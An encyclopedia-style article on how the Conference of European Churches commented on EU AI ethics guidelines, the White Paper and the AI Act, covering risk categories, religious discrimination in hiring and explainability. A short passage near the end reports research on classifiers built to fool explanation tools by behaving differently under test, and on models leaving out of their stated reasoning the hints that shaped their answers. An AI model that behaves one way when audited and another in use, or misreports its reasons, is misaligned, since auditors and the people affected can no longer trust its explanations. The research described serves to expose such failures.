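# The Conference of European Churches on artificial intelligence and EU technology regulation

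## What the Conference of European Churches is and how it reaches EU lawmakers

The Conference of European Churches (CEC) is a fellowship of Orthodox, Protestant, Anglican and Old Catholic churches that speaks for its members to the European Union and the Council of Europe. It has taken part in the EU's debate on governing artificial intelligence since 2019, when it responded to draft ethics guidelines from an expert group appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive. In June 2020 a group of CEC's experts commented on the Commission's White Paper on AI, the consultation document that preceded the EU's AI law. CEC has also raised the subject in joint papers with the Catholic bishops' office in Brussels. In November 2025 it signed an updated charter between European churches, which has a section on new technologies, and in June 2026 it sent a Danish professor of AI ethics to a Commission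 seminar.

### Who belongs to CEC

Churches from both sides of the Iron Curtain founded CEC in Nyborg, Denmark, in 1959 to stay in contact with each other. The 1964 assembly met on a ship in the Baltic because delegates from eastern Europe could not get visas.

CEC says on its *Member churches* page that it currently has 114 member churches. The list in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has 116 entries, but the Orthodox Church in the Czech Lands and Slovakia and the Methodist Church in Ireland each appear twice, so it names 114 churches. These include the Russian Orthodox Church, which suspended its membership in 2008 or 2009 (CEC has printed both years). Without it there are 113, the number Jones (2023) gave for June 2023 in *Archbishop Nikitas let us move forward together in the Lord*. CEC used both 113 and 114 in its report to that year's assembly.

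A small share of CEC's member churches pays most of its membership fees. According to *Churches Shaping Europe's Future* (CEC, 2023), 14 churches supplied 90% of the fees between 2019 and 2022, and the Protestant Church in Germany alone paid 38%. When the German church announced cuts, CEC reduced its permanent staff from the equivalent of 11.75 full-time posts in early 2019 to 8 in 2023.

The Roman Catholic Church is not a member of CEC, but CEC works with two Catholic bodies. Its usual partner on EU matters is COMECE, the Commission of the Bishops' Conferences of the European Union. The other is the Council of European Bishops' Conferences, which covers the whole continent and joined CEC in issuing the Charta Oecumenica, a charter of shared commitments between churches, in 2001 and a revised version in 2025.

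CEC is also separate from the World Council of Churches, though the two share many members and for decades had their headquarters in the same building in Geneva. The World Council's statement on AI, reported in its *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*, came from its own governing body, the central committee, and is not a CEC position.

### The Church and Society Commission

CEC took over its Brussels work from the European Ecumenical Commission for Church and Society. In their joint paper *Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2010), COMECE and CEC say that body's regular meetings with the European Commission began with a 1990 initiative of Jacques Delors, then the Commission's president. COMECE joined the meetings in 1994–95. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) gives a later start, Delors's 1994 initiative "A soul for Europe",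 which looked for an ethical and spiritual side to European integration.

In 1999 the ecumenical commission merged with CEC and became its Church and Society Commission, with offices in Brussels and Strasbourg. It kept a good deal of independence, which not everyone liked. The Church of England's delegates to CEC's 2013 assembly in Budapest complained of "a lack of transparency" about CEC's overall work and the role of the Geneva office. In the Church of England's *The Conference of European Churches (Fourteenth Assembly)* (2014), they describe how the assembly abolished the independent commissions, put all the work under one general secretary and voted to move the headquarters to Brussels. CEC completed the integration in 2014.

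By then the Church and Society Commission was already working on technology. From 25 to 27 April 2012 it held a consultation in Brussels on human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's abilities beyond what health requires. CEC's *Human Enhancement* (2012) records about 50 participants, mostly from churches, with others from politics, ethics and science. CEC and STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, held a workshop at the Parliament that drew about a hundred people.

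The participants dismissed the transhumanist programme of overcoming human limits by technical means as "illusory and utopian", but allowed that some forms of enhancement might express Christian freedom. Several of their worries were not specifically religious: people might feel under social pressure to enhance themselves, commercial interests might override the principles of bioethics, and nobody yet knew the long-term effects of interventions such as deep brain stimulation. They also thought the concept of "enhancement" was too vague and wanted to look at particular cases. They closed by urging the churches of Europe to do more work in the field, and made no specific request to lawmakers.

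According to CEC's *Preparatory Committee for a Conference on Human Enhancement*, the seven-member committee that prepared the event was also meant to plan CEC's future agenda in science and technology and to develop common church positions towards the European institutions on bioethics and biotechnology. One member, Brendan McCarthy of the Church of England, later sat in the group that wrote CEC's 2020 comment on AI. This shows some continuity in people and subject, though in 2012 the subject was still mainly medicine.

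### The Thematic Group

CEC's Governing Board, which leads the organisation between assemblies, created six working groups at a meeting in Strasbourg in May 2019 (*CEC finalises strategic plans, Governing Board makes decisions*, 2019). One of them covered "Science, bioethics and technology". According to CEC's *Thematic Work Groups 2019-2023* (2019), its mandate was to follow developments in science, technology and human rights, reflect on them theologically, keep member churches informed and bring different ethical and theological approaches into the discussion. The mandate does not mention AI or dialogue with the EU. The board assigned EU dialogue to the group on economic and ecological justice. CEC responded to the draft ethics guidelines before the science, bioethics and technology group existed, so the response was not the group's work.

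By June 2020 the group had a new name, the Thematic Group on Science, New Technologies and Christian Ethics. CEC's *White paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists twelve members:

- Konstantinos Kornarakis (Church of Greece), Bishop Maximos of Melitene (Ecumenical Patriarchate) and Julija Vidovic (Serbian Orthodox Church)
- Ulrik Nissen, Johann-Christian Pöder and Henrikki Benjamin Pöntinen, from the Lutheran churches of Denmark, Estonia and Finland
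- Thomas Zeilinger (Protestant Church in Germany) and Luca Savarino, who represented Waldensians, Methodists, Baptists and Lutherans in Italy
- Brendan McCarthy (Church of England)
- John Jacobs (Council of Churches in the Netherlands)
- Alexei Bodrov (St Andrew's Biblical Theological Institute) and Konstantinos Zormpas (Orthodox Academy of Crete), both through Oikosnet, a partner organisation of CEC

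The last three came from partner bodies, not member churches. No Old Catholic church had a member in the group. Five of the twelve carry a professor's title, but the list gives no disciplines, so it is hard to tell how many were scientists rather than theologians. The comment draws on Finnish research into technology design as well as theology, so the group's reading was fairly broad.

Sören Lenz, a pastor and CEC's executive secretary in Strasbourg, coordinated the group, and Vidovic moderated it. In CEC's announcement of the 2020 comment, Lenz called the group's members "experts and scientists from CEC Member Churches".

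The group appears to have lapsed. Its term ran from 2019 to 2023, and CEC's 2025 annual report lists a steering group for its peace initiative on Ukraine but no thematic groups. The Conference of European Churches (2021) announced in December 2021 that it would close the Strasbourg office, and Lenz left the staff on 1 January 2023. *Call and Witness Q&A*, a CEC paper for member churches about the restructuring, explained that the secretariat would employ fewer subject specialists and rely on expertise in the member churches. In keeping with this plan, CEC's representative at the 2026 seminar was Thomas Ploug of Aalborg University, who comes from the Evangelical-Lutheran Church in Denmark, according to CEC's *CEC contributes to EU dialogue on ethical and social impact* (2026).

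### Three routes to the institutions

CEC prefers "advocacy" and "dialogue" to "lobbying", but acknowledges in the same Q&A that it tries to influence political decisions and is listed in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that do so. Its page *Dialogue with the EU institutions* mentions seminars, meetings of religious leaders, talks with Council presidencies, ad hoc events and replies to consultations. Three routes matter for its work on AI.

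The Commission opens a public consultation by publishing a document or a questionnaire, usually before it drafts a law, and setting a deadline for replies. CEC replies in writing, on the same terms as companies, universities and private citizens. The Commission normally publishes a summary of all the replies, but it does not have to answer respondents individually or follow their suggestions. CEC used this route in November 2025 to contribute to the Commission's planned strategy on fairness between generations. The annual report lists the safe handling of digitalisation and AI among the principles in CEC's input.

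Churches do have a special standing under Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Its third paragraph commits the EU to an "open, transparent and regular dialogue" with them. Philosophical and non-confessional bodies, such as humanist associations, have the same standing, so the privilege is not exclusively religious. The guidelines of the European Commission (2017), which it first published in 2013, explain how the dialogue works:

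1. Either the Commission or a church may propose a topic on the EU's agenda, provided that the other agrees.
2. The two sides choose the format together. It may be a seminar, a bilateral meeting, a written exchange or a meeting with the Commission's president.
3. Either may decline a particular event without breaching its obligations.
4. The Commission publishes information about the dialogue on its website.

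For a seminar, CEC typically provides a speaker, and the officials in the room can respond in the discussion. The treaty obliges the Union to hold the dialogue, but it does not oblige anyone to act on what the churches say, or even to reply in writing.

In their 2010 paper, CEC and COMECE suggested an annual meeting before the Commission settled its work programme, and joint preparation and follow-up for the high-level meetings. The Commission's guidelines include neither this timing nor a duty to follow up. Christian Krieger, CEC's president until 2023, wrote in his report to that year's assembly that the people in the dialogue changed regularly and that some of them were not very representative.

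The Parliament also holds its own Article 17 events, which can cause confusion. Basilica.ro's *Church leaders, EU officials discuss Artificial Intelligence's impact on human dignity* describes two seminars on AI in Brussels on 8 and 9 June 2026. The Commission hosted the first, where Ploug spoke. The Parliament held the second, on health and well-being, and COMECE took part (COMECE, 2026).

The presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws, passes to a different country every six months. CEC and COMECE write a joint presidency paper on the incoming country's priorities on their own initiative and ask to discuss it with a minister, usually together with churches from that country. In 2025 they met Poland's minister for EU affairs in April and Denmark's minister for ecclesiastical affairs in November. Any reply the minister gives is spoken and not legally binding.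 A presidency can put a subject on the agenda and broker compromises, but it cannot decide for the other governments. The churches also have other subjects to raise in the limited time with a minister. The annual report's accounts of both meetings cover Ukraine, migration and enlargement, but not AI.

### The EU's rules on AI, 2018 to 2028

The most useful route depends on what stage a text has reached. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published draft ethics guidelines for comment in December 2018 and the final version, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, in April 2019. These guidelines were voluntary. The White Paper of February 2020 was the first step towards binding rules, and it also came with a public consultation.

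On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. The proposal then went to the Parliament and the Council, and a church body that wanted a change had to persuade one of them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to apply in stages. Those for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, and those for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law were due a year later.

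An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has since postponed those dates. The European Commission announced that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

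## The 2019 response to the EU's draft ethics guidelines

The Commission began consulting religious and humanist bodies about AI before the Expert Group had published anything. According to Wired-Gov's *AI* (2018), twelve representatives of humanist and other non-confessional organisations met Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the Commission, on 18 June 2018. Churches and other religious organisations followed on 10 September.

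### The Article 17 meetings

The European Commission's *Meeting on the Commission's approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records comments at the September meeting from COMECE, the Protestant Church in Germany, the Anglican Church, the Greek Orthodox Church and several others, but none from CEC. CEC may have attended without speaking. Some of the churches that spoke belong to CEC, but they spoke on their own behalf.

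The Greek Orthodox Church saw a risk that AI would turn humans into machines. The report also lists ten "commandments" for AI by the Anglican Bishop of Oxford, one of which would prohibit giving AI autonomous power to hurt or destroy. COMECE complained that it had found it difficult to register as a religious organisation on the European AI Alliance, the online forum where officials wanted most of the debate to take place. The officials acknowledged the problem and promised that the forum's administrators would deal with it.

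The 52-member Expert Group published its draft on 18 December 2018, and the Commission invited its Article 17 partners to discuss it on 9 January 2019. The European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) shows that CEC spoke this time. Its representative, whose name is blacked out, welcomed the draft but asked about the role of military interests in the EU's approach to AI research. The representative also found the draft's view of human beings individualistic and thought it lacked concern for the environmental impact of AI.

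An official replied that the EU had no army, that the European Defence Fund had a strict mandate and that research funding was strictly civilian. "Dual-use" projects, whose results can serve both civilian and military ends, got extra ethics scrutiny. The remark about civilian funding presumably referred to the EU's general research programme, since the Defence Fund exists to pay for military technology. On the environment, the official wanted to stress how AI could help people manage resources better, which did not answer the worry about the damage AI itself might do. The report records no answer on individualism. CEC put all three points in writing about three weeks later.

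### CEC's arguments

CEC's written response of 1 February 2019 contains little theology. It does not mention God or the Bible, and an environmental or human rights group could have made many of the same requests. CEC claimed special competence for religion on one subject, the longer-term prospect of artificial consciousness and machines that make moral decisions. The Expert Group had not agreed on how worrying this prospect was and had asked for comments. CEC answered that the matter went beyond law and injustice to the nature of the human being, and that religions were therefore an "indispensable interlocutor".

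The first objection from the Conference of European Churches (2019) was to the claim in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that "no legal vacuum currently exists". It expected rapid changes in AI to undermine existing law, and asked how regulation would handle intellectual property, civil rights and liability when new technologies did not fit the rules. The next month, Kritikos (2019) made a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, a briefing for the European Parliament, writing that existing legal structures were struggling with machines that learn by themselves and whose workings are opaque.

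CEC and the Expert Group were closer than CEC's wording suggests, though. The Expert Group had claimed only that Europe already had some rules that apply to AI, which could still have serious gaps. It had left the question of revising them to a later report.

CEC's broadest criticism was that the draft focused too much on the individual. The Expert Group had written that the goal of AI ethics was to identify how AI can affect "the good life of individuals". CEC doubted that AI ethics has a single goal and wanted an approach that "decentralizes the individual human" and takes community life, the common good and ecology seriously. It applied this criticism to particular requirements, such as "design for all", the requirement that everyone be able to use a product regardless of age, disability or social status. A voice assistant could meet this requirement for every user and still speed the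 decline of a minority language. CEC therefore wanted developers to ask whether a system threatens a language or culture.

The Expert Group had acknowledged that its principles might lead to different conclusions for an individual and for society. It offered "no set way" to resolve such conflicts and suggested going back to the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. CEC was right that this gave little guidance, but it did not explain how to weigh the individual against society either. It only recommended re-examining the relationship between the individual and its context.

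CEC was more specific about the environment. The Expert Group had written that environmentally friendly AI "may be considered" part of avoiding harm. CEC wanted the guidelines to give ecological concerns the same weight as human well-being and prosperity. It also asked for references to the Paris climate agreement and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, although the draft already cited the UN goals.

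CEC also wanted the definition of stakeholders to include everyone whom AI affects, such as people scanned by facial recognition cameras. The Expert Group had addressed its guidelines to those who develop, deploy or use AI. CEC asked for special consideration for children, since others decide for them. The disagreement was partly about the purpose of the guidelines. They had to set out duties for someone, and people scanned by a camera have none to fulfil, though their interest in how the camera works is a reason to consult them.

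The draft named children, minorities, disabled people, elderly people and immigrants as examples of vulnerable groups. CEC asked the Expert Group to add women, refugees, and Indigenous and traditional peoples. It wrote that recent cases of bias showed that "racialized and queer people" were also especially vulnerable.

The Expert Group had concentrated on flawed data as a cause of bias and recommended diverse design teams. CEC argued that bias can also enter before anyone collects data, when people choose which problems to research. Better data would not help a group whose problems nobody had chosen to study. CEC therefore proposed diversifying the research field itself.

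CEC thought the draft's section on accountability should have distinguished between moral, legal, financial and technical accountability. The Expert Group gave the example of a system that misreads a medicine claim and wrongly refuses to reimburse it. The insurer may owe the patient money, a court may find that the insurer broke the law, and an engineer may have to explain the error, but whether anyone is morally to blame is a separate question.

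CEC added that companies and governments often want secrecy for competitive or national security reasons, while trustworthy AI requires "full disclosure", at least in part. It did not say how much secrecy would be acceptable.

Finally, CEC proposed new questions for the developers' checklist, covering whether the supply chain involves conflict minerals, slavery or child labour, whether the system concentrates social, political or military power, and how it will affect future generations. The Expert Group had already mentioned in a footnote that minerals for batteries mostly come from uncertified mines and contribute to inhumane treatment. CEC's first question would have made this part of developers' checks. A company can trace its suppliers with effort, but it is harder to see how it could answer the question about future generations.

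### Weapons and military research

The Expert Group's draft had a section on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It warned of an uncontrollable arms race and supported a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that called for a common, legally binding position. It also suggested that such weapons could reduce collateral damage.

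CEC did not ask for a ban. It complained that the section left out the EU's own involvement in military robotics and AI through the European Defence Fund, where it saw a significant "possibility for conflict", apparently between the EU's ethical aims and its spending. It also objected that the section did not mention existing arms races, the difficulty of negotiating arms treaties for AI, or the likelihood that terrorist groups would get round even well-meant rules. CEC saw a related problem with the draft's demand that people should always know when they are dealing with a machine, because some security and military technologies have to be covert by design. Its example was a "bird of prey" that is really a surveillance drone.

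The final guidelines kept autonomous weapons among their examples of critical concerns, but did not discuss the Defence Fund. Article 2 of the later AI Act exempts systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers reasoned that national security is the responsibility of the member states, and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The Act still applies if a company also sells the same system for civilian purposes.

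The Act therefore does not settle CEC's question about military funding. The 2021 regulation establishing the Defence Fund partly resolves it by barring the Fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people, but other kinds of military AI remain eligible.

### From the draft to the final guidelines

The Expert Group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The table compares it with the draft on the points where CEC had asked for a change.

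| CEC's request | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the assurance about existing law | "No legal vacuum currently exists" | Existing laws apply to AI, but may lag behind technology |
| Count everyone affected as a stakeholder | Addresses those who develop, deploy or use AI | Defines stakeholders to include people affected directly or indirectly |
| Put ecology on a par with human well-being | Part of the principle of avoiding harm | A separate requirement on societal and environmental well-being |
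| Name more vulnerable groups | Children, minorities, disabled and elderly people, immigrants | A list that includes women, but not refugees or Indigenous peoples |
| Recognise bias in the choice of research questions | Bias in data; diverse design teams | Bias in data and programming; diverse hiring |
| Separate four kinds of accountability and address secrecy | Compensation, finding fault, reconciliation | Audits and redress; no general duty to disclose business models |
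| Ask about labour and minerals in the supply chain | A footnote on mining | Encourages an environmentally friendly supply chain |
| Discuss the European Defence Fund | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The clearest change is the requirement on societal and environmental well-being. The Expert Group cut its ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them, as it did with robustness and safety, and with privacy and data governance. Only societal and environmental well-being had no counterpart among the original ten. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises this requirement as meaning that AI should benefit all human beings, including future generations, and should be sustainable and environmentally friendly. Developers should also consider other living beings and the effects on society. CEC had asked for attention to all of these, but it did not get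 the change of perspective it wanted, because the guidelines remained "human-centric" and the environment became one requirement among seven.

Comparing the draft and final guidelines cannot show whether CEC's comment led to the new requirement. The Expert Group received more than 500 comments, its draft already contained material on the environment, and some of its members may have wanted the change anyway. Signs of CEC's more unusual requests would be better evidence of influence, but the Expert Group did not take up the Defence Fund, the choice of research questions or the four kinds of accountability. CEC's comment may still have added some weight to a request that others shared.

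### Whose view the response expresses

CEC complained about the timetable. The draft came out shortly before Christmas, when churches are busy and other people are on holiday, and CEC found it too difficult to consult its members in the 22 days before the January meeting. For churches that follow the Julian calendar, such as the Serbian Orthodox Church, Christmas fell on 7 January, two days before the meeting.

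The Commission's report of that meeting gives 18 January as the deadline for written comments, as did Research Professional News (2018) when the draft appeared. However, the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) gives 1 February as the end of the consultation. The Commission evidently extended the deadline by two weeks, so CEC replied on the last day.

The extension also matters for the complaint, because CEC had another 23 days after the meeting, and it is unclear from the response whether it consulted the churches in that time. CEC named no authors or approving body in the response or in the short notice announcing it on 13 February (Conference of European Churches, 2019). In 2020, by contrast, the Conference of European Churches named its Thematic Group as the author of its comment on the White Paper.

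The 2019 text is best read as the position of CEC as an organisation, probably drafted by its staff or advisers. It does not show what the 114 member churches thought, and some might well have objected to parts of it. For example, it is hard to imagine every Orthodox member church choosing the term "queer people", even though the remark concerns the harm that biased systems do, not sexual ethics.

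### The Parliament seminar of March 2019

CEC had one more opportunity to speak before the final guidelines came out, at the European Parliament's own Article 17 seminar on the ethics of AI on 19 March 2019. The Parliament's programme, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists Julija Vidovic, a professor of bioethics at the Saint-Serge institute of Orthodox theology, as CEC's speaker. She was on the second panel, on AI in the service of society, with speakers for COMECE and the European Humanist Federation and a Finnish head teacher who develops curricula for Islamic education. The four speakers had half an hour in total. The Protestant Church in Germany had its own speaker on the first panel, the theologian Peter Dabrock.

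The consultation had closed by then, but the Expert Group was still revising its text. One of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, introduced Vidovic's panel, which gave her a chance to present CEC's case to someone who could influence the final version.

The published accounts do not make clear what she said. The Baha'i International Community's *EU seeks guidance from religious and non-confessional organizations* quotes Metzinger and COMECE's speaker, Dominique Lambert, but does not mention her. JESC's *Artificial Intelligence and ethical concerns*, a short report from a Jesuit centre, describes a debate about legal responsibility, job losses, privacy and election hacking without naming any speakers. The seminar also covered gaps in liability law, which CEC had raised in February, but the report does not attribute the point to anyone.

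## The 2020 comment on the White Paper and what the AI Act did with its requests

CEC's comment on the White Paper is much more openly theological than its 2019 response. The Thematic Group wrote it under four headings: human dignity, religious discrimination, social effects and ecology. CEC dated it 15 June 2020, the day after the European Commission closed the consultation. The Commission evidently still accepted it, since *Religious or Belief Actors and the European Commission's White Paper* (Galassini, 2021) includes it among the replies of eleven religious and philosophical organisations.

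CEC also filled in the Commission's questionnaire. It supported new legislation but, according to Galassini, gave no opinion on several contested questions, including biometric identification in public places. The written comment is therefore the better guide to what the group wanted.

### Freedom, dignity and human-centric AI

The group started from the belief that human beings are God's likeness on earth, which gives them dignity, freedom and responsibility. It understood freedom as "communal and communicative", not only as an individual's right to be free of duties. It added that dignity "is only achieved where mutual solidarity is extended". Taken literally, this would make a person's dignity depend on how others behave, whereas the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights calls dignity inviolable. The group probably meant that everyone has dignity but needs others' support to live accordingly.

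Some of the group's policy requests follow from its premise that freedom depends on relationships. If so, a regulator who looks only for harm to individual users will miss some of it. The group therefore wanted the Coordinated Plan, the joint AI plan of the Commission and the member states, to make societal and environmental well-being a key principle. The White Paper had said only that the plan "could" do so. The group also asked for a dialogue platform where governments, companies, unions, churches and others would discuss AI while lawmakers drafted the rules. The AI Act created an advisory forum for business, civil society and academia, but the forum advises on how to apply the Act and reserves no place for churches.

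Other requests, such as more risk categories and stronger rights over data, do not depend on theology. The group called graded risks "more appropriate in an anthropological perspective" but did not explain why.

The group welcomed the Commission's human-centric approach and encouraged the EU to follow it, although in 2019 CEC had wanted AI ethics to be less centred on the individual. The two positions are compatible on the individual and society, because the group gave "human-centric" a broader meaning, writing that people live "in a rich setting of relations and roles". COMECE's *Annex to the public consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly supported human-centric AI while insisting that human life has a "community dimension".

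The two CEC texts are less consistent on nature. In 2019 CEC wanted the guidelines to address "rights and responsibilities toward all life". The 2020 group also refused to see nature as a mere commodity, but it wanted environmental policy to proceed "in a human-centric way" and did not mention rights for other species. It listed humanity's superiority over other forms of life among the principles behind human rights that AI might challenge. The group did not comment on the change, which may simply reflect different authors.

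### Two risk categories or five

The Commission intended its new duties to apply only to "high-risk" applications. In the White Paper, the European Commission proposed a test with two conditions, and an application had to meet both:

1. It belongs to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list these sectors exhaustively.
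2. The particular use is also likely to create significant risks, such as injury or serious effects on someone's legal rights.

Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but normally not the second. The Commission also wanted to treat some uses as high-risk in every sector, notably recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd.

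The group accepted a risk-based approach but objected to having only two categories, "high-risk" and "no-high-risk", warning that this could exclude "a great deal of risk" from regulation. The warning was somewhat overstated, because existing rules, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, would still apply to systems not classed as high-risk. But there was a real gap, since a program that sets insurance premiums could do serious harm and still be exempt from the new duties if insurance was not on the list of sectors.

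The group preferred a scheme from Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), which advised the federal government. The commission proposed judging each system by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, including harm to society as a whole. The table sets the scheme's five levels beside their nearest equivalents in the AI Act.

| Potential for harm | German proposal | Nearest equivalent in the AI Act |
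|---|---|---|
| 1. None or negligible | No special measures | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |
| 2. Some | Measures such as disclosure, a published risk assessment and later checks | Disclosure duties for certain uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes |
| 3. Regular or significant | Possible approval before use | High-risk duties; the provider usually assesses its own system |
| 4. Serious | Possible live access for regulators | The same high-risk duties |
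| 5. Untenable | Complete or partial ban | A list of prohibited practices |

The group named only four of the scheme's grades: "low", "certain", "regular" and "big". ("Certain" is apparently a literal translation of the German *gewiss*, which here means "some".) The group left out the level for bans and did not ask for a ban on any use of AI. Galassini attributes to CEC a call for binding rules on military AI, but the comment does not mention weapons. Galassini may have meant the Protestant Church in Germany, which is named in the preceding sentence.

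Many others disliked the Commission's test too. The Commission received more than 1,250 contributions. Wahl, in *Commission*, reports that 42.5% of those who answered the questionnaire wanted to limit new rules to high-risk applications, while 30.6% were sceptical of this. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analysed 408 position papers. In at least 74 of them, respondents called the definition of high risk unclear or said it needed improvement. Many thought two risk categories too simple, while some thought the definition too broad and others too narrow. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers recorded no more than three main arguments from each paper.

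At least six papers asked for the German scheme. According to Galassini, CEC, COMECE, the Protestant Church in Germany and the German Catholic bishops' office all favoured it. The first three submitted papers, so churches may account for a good part of this small number. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* raised a milder objection, calling the test clear but expecting difficulties in complex cases. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021) went further and opposed limiting the law to high-risk uses at all.

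In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission compared options from voluntary labels to mandatory duties for all AI. It chose mandatory duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, and its proposal added bans and disclosure duties. The final Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act therefore has more than the two categories CEC had criticised, and it dropped the requirement that a risky use also belong to a risky sector. The pricing of life and health insurance is now on the high-risk list.

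However, the duties do not increase gradually as the group wanted. Broadly the same duties apply to a program that marks exams and one that helps to assess asylum claims. For a system with some potential for harm that is not on the high-risk list, there may be no new duties, or only a duty to disclose that it is AI. The Commission must assess every year whether to amend the list, according to the consultation form that the digital rights organisation Access Now answered.

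It is hard to say how much risk remains outside the high-risk list. The impact assessment assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament concerned about the cost of compliance, doubted this because the proposal's broad definitions might cover basic software. Even if he was right, the number of systems on the list would not measure how much harm the others could do.

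### A job applicant from a conservative church

The group was especially worried that AI might disadvantage people because of their religion. It imagined a job applicant from a church "with a particularly conservative tendency" and asked whether an AI system might treat this as a reason not to hire them. It seems to have overlooked that the Commission already planned to classify all recruitment software as high-risk, so the two-category scheme would have covered this example.

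Suppose an applicant for a bookkeeping job mentions on her CV that she leads a youth group at such a church, and the employer's software lowers her score for it. The AI Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider has to examine the training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The employer has to tell applicants that it is using the system. These duties, which lawmakers have postponed to December 2027, might prevent the lower score, but they do not themselves make it unlawful to reject her because of it. Most private employers also do not have to carry out the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that the Act requires of public bodies.

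The Act's only ban that mentions religion has applied since February 2025. It prohibits systems that sort individuals by using biometric data to infer their religious beliefs, among other sensitive characteristics. It would cover a video-interview tool that claimed to recognise an applicant's religion from her face. It would not cover the bookkeeper's case, because a line on a CV is not biometric data.

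The General Data Protection Regulation gives her more protection. It forbids an employer to process data that reveal religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition includes data that reveal such characteristics indirectly, so data about the youth group could be covered even if the applicant never states what she believes. But another exception applies to data that a person has "manifestly made public", which may include her open posts on social media.

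The regulation also restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself be such a decision if whoever uses the score relies heavily on it. The rule does not cover a recruiter who looks at the score but also makes their own assessment of the application.

The EU's 2000 directive on equal treatment in employment covers the discrimination itself, whether a person or a program applies the selection criteria. The group had asked whether the "improved thinking" of AI might one day justify religious discrimination. In the bookkeeper's case it cannot, because an employer cannot excuse direct discrimination by showing that the software predicts performance well. If the program instead marked down everyone who is unavailable on Sundays, that might be indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify if Sunday work is an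 appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

The directive's weakness is that discrimination can be hard to prove. The applicant must establish facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to disprove it, and she may know only that she did not get the job. In 2012 the Court ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whether the employer hired someone else, though a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer. An opaque scoring system makes such facts even harder for her to establish, so the group was right to connect discrimination with transparency.

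The group did not discuss churches as employers. The directive lets them require a particular religion where the nature of the job genuinely calls for it. In 2018, in a case about a German Protestant welfare organisation, the Court ruled that national courts must be able to review such requirements. A church that buys recruitment software would therefore have to decide which posts allow the software to consider religion.

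### Could existing technology explain any system?

The group acknowledged that it is not always possible to explain why a "black box" system produced a result. It then claimed that state-of-the-art technology could measure how much each input contributed, that this "would make any system explainable", and that only AI with such explanations is ethical.

One of the best known methods of this kind uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a result fairly among the things that contributed to it. Suppose the recruitment software gives the bookkeeper 70 points, but only 50 if her CV mentions the youth group, a Bible college or both. If it mentions both, the method adds the two lines in each possible order. The first line added lowers the score by 20 points and the second has no further effect, so the average reduction for each line is 10 points. She would learn that religious items had lowered her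 score, but not that deleting just one of them would make no difference, or why the software had learned to penalise them.

Such methods can also mislead an investigator, as Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), a few months before the group published its comment. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial cases that the explanation tools use for testing. The tools then reported harmless reasons for the decisions.

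Large language models are harder still. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced the internal steps of one of Anthropic's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), but their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Asking the model for its reasons is not a reliable substitute. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave models hints to the answers to test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

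The group's claim was therefore wrong in 2020, and the spread of language models has made it less plausible. The AI Act sets a lower requirement, that providers make high-risk systems transparent enough for employers and other users to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

### Tracing apps and the people who design AI

Under social effects, the group argued that designers should consider human needs from the start, because later assessments come too late to avoid some moral trade-offs. Its example was Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, many of which put privacy at risk by monitoring users centrally. In announcing the comment, the Conference of European Churches added that these apps could affect freedom of religion. A central record of contacts could show, for instance, who had attended the same religious service.

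The group praised DP3T, a decentralised alternative. Phones using it broadcast random, changing identifiers and store those they receive from nearby phones. A person who tests positive can upload the keys to their identifiers. Other phones download these keys and check them against the identifiers they have stored, so the central server never receives a record of who met whom.

DP3T is a good example of building privacy into a design, but a weaker one for the group's wider argument. It relies on cryptography, not AI, and most of its designers were computer scientists. It also involved a trade-off, since health authorities did not get data that could have helped them study how the virus spread.

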